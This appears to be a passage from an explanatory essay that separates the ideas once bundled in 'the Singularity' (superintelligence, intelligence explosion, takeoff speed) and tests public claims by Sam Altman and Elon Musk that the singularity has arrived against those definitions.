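The replacement terms separate ideas that "Singularity" used to cover together. "Superintelligence" is a kind of mind, "intelligence explosion" is a process that might produce one, and "takeoff" describes how quickly the change happens. This lets people state positions that the old word obscured. AISafety.info's examples include Christiano, who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary work by human engineers might produce a big enough jump before AI begins to improve itself. According to AISafety.info,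 the new terms' meanings also overlap and change.

Outside research, the older word "Singularity" remained in use, defined by its outcome. *Technological singularity*, a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article, defines it as a hypothetical event in which technological growth "accelerates beyond human control" and changes civilisation unpredictably. It then presents Good's intelligence explosion as the most popular theory of how this might happen.

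### Announcements that it has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and the takeoff had started, but superintelligence had not yet arrived, though it was close. He called the use of existing AI tools to build better ones a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit".

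Altman's definition is closest to Kurzweil's because both describe a long exponential curve. Altman writes that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". If so, its shape doesn't show that the takeoff started in 2025 rather than in 1995.

Altman also uses "event horizon" differently from Vinge. In physics, it is the edge of a black hole, from which nothing that crosses can return. Altman seems to have meant a point of no return rather than a limit on prediction, because he went on to make plenty of predictions. He expected AI to work out new insights in 2026 and robots perhaps to do useful work in 2027. He thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. Fortune (2025) used the phrase in yet another sense, for the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

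Max More returned to the subject in "The Non-Singular Singularity", published on 24 August 2025 as the second part of a series in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. A reader's comment quotes More asking whether people could keep "AC" but avoid "IE and a PH". The abbreviations evidently stand for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. More could want the first without the other two only because he treated them as separate, whereas someone who defined the Singularity by all three would have to support or oppose it as a whole.

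Another reader doubted that change was accelerating at all. By the reader's figures, US productivity grew by 110% from 1950 to 1985 (about 2.1% a year) but by only 79% from 1985 to 2020 (about 1.7% a year). In reply, More agreed that recent decades did little to support a smooth exponential. He said that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, a "phase change", and that AI might bring one, though he had seen no sign of it so far. If the Singularity depends on such a break, the productivity figures don't count against it, but steady growth up to now is no evidence for it either.

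In July 2026 Altman went further and told the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." News organisations differed in how they explained what he meant. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a threshold at which AI can improve itself, unleashing rapid progress. Al Jazeera's report, which the Dominican Republic Post ran as *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* (2026), began with AI surpassing human intelligence and becoming harder to control, and added a few paragraphs later that the AI would be able to enhance itself.

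To check the claim under ABC's definition, one would look at how much AI research AI does without help. Under Al Jazeera's opening definition, one would instead compare AI with people and then see whether people could still control it. Altman's remarks fit neither definition very well, because Al Jazeera reports him as saying that the move into the singularity is gradual. He took the same view in his essay, and it makes the Singularity a period people live through, without a first day.

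Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and also develops AI, came closer to the threshold view. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", he wrote on 22 November 2026. "Welcome to the Singularity." Mark (2026) used the post as the headline of *Elon Musk*. Musk announced the arrival of a kind of mind and mentioned no effects, but he set the bar at superintelligence, well above Yudkowsky's "big or small". Under Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, his claim goes well beyond the evidence.

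Musk used the word much more loosely the same day. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post, reproduces a news report that he had also written "Welcome to the singularity" about a new version of Tesla's self-driving software, which he said was 25 times safer. Safer driving software could save many lives, but it is neither a greater-than-human intelligence nor a transformation of the world. Here the word seems to mean little more than impressive progress, as it did for the people who thought the iPhone was the Singularity.
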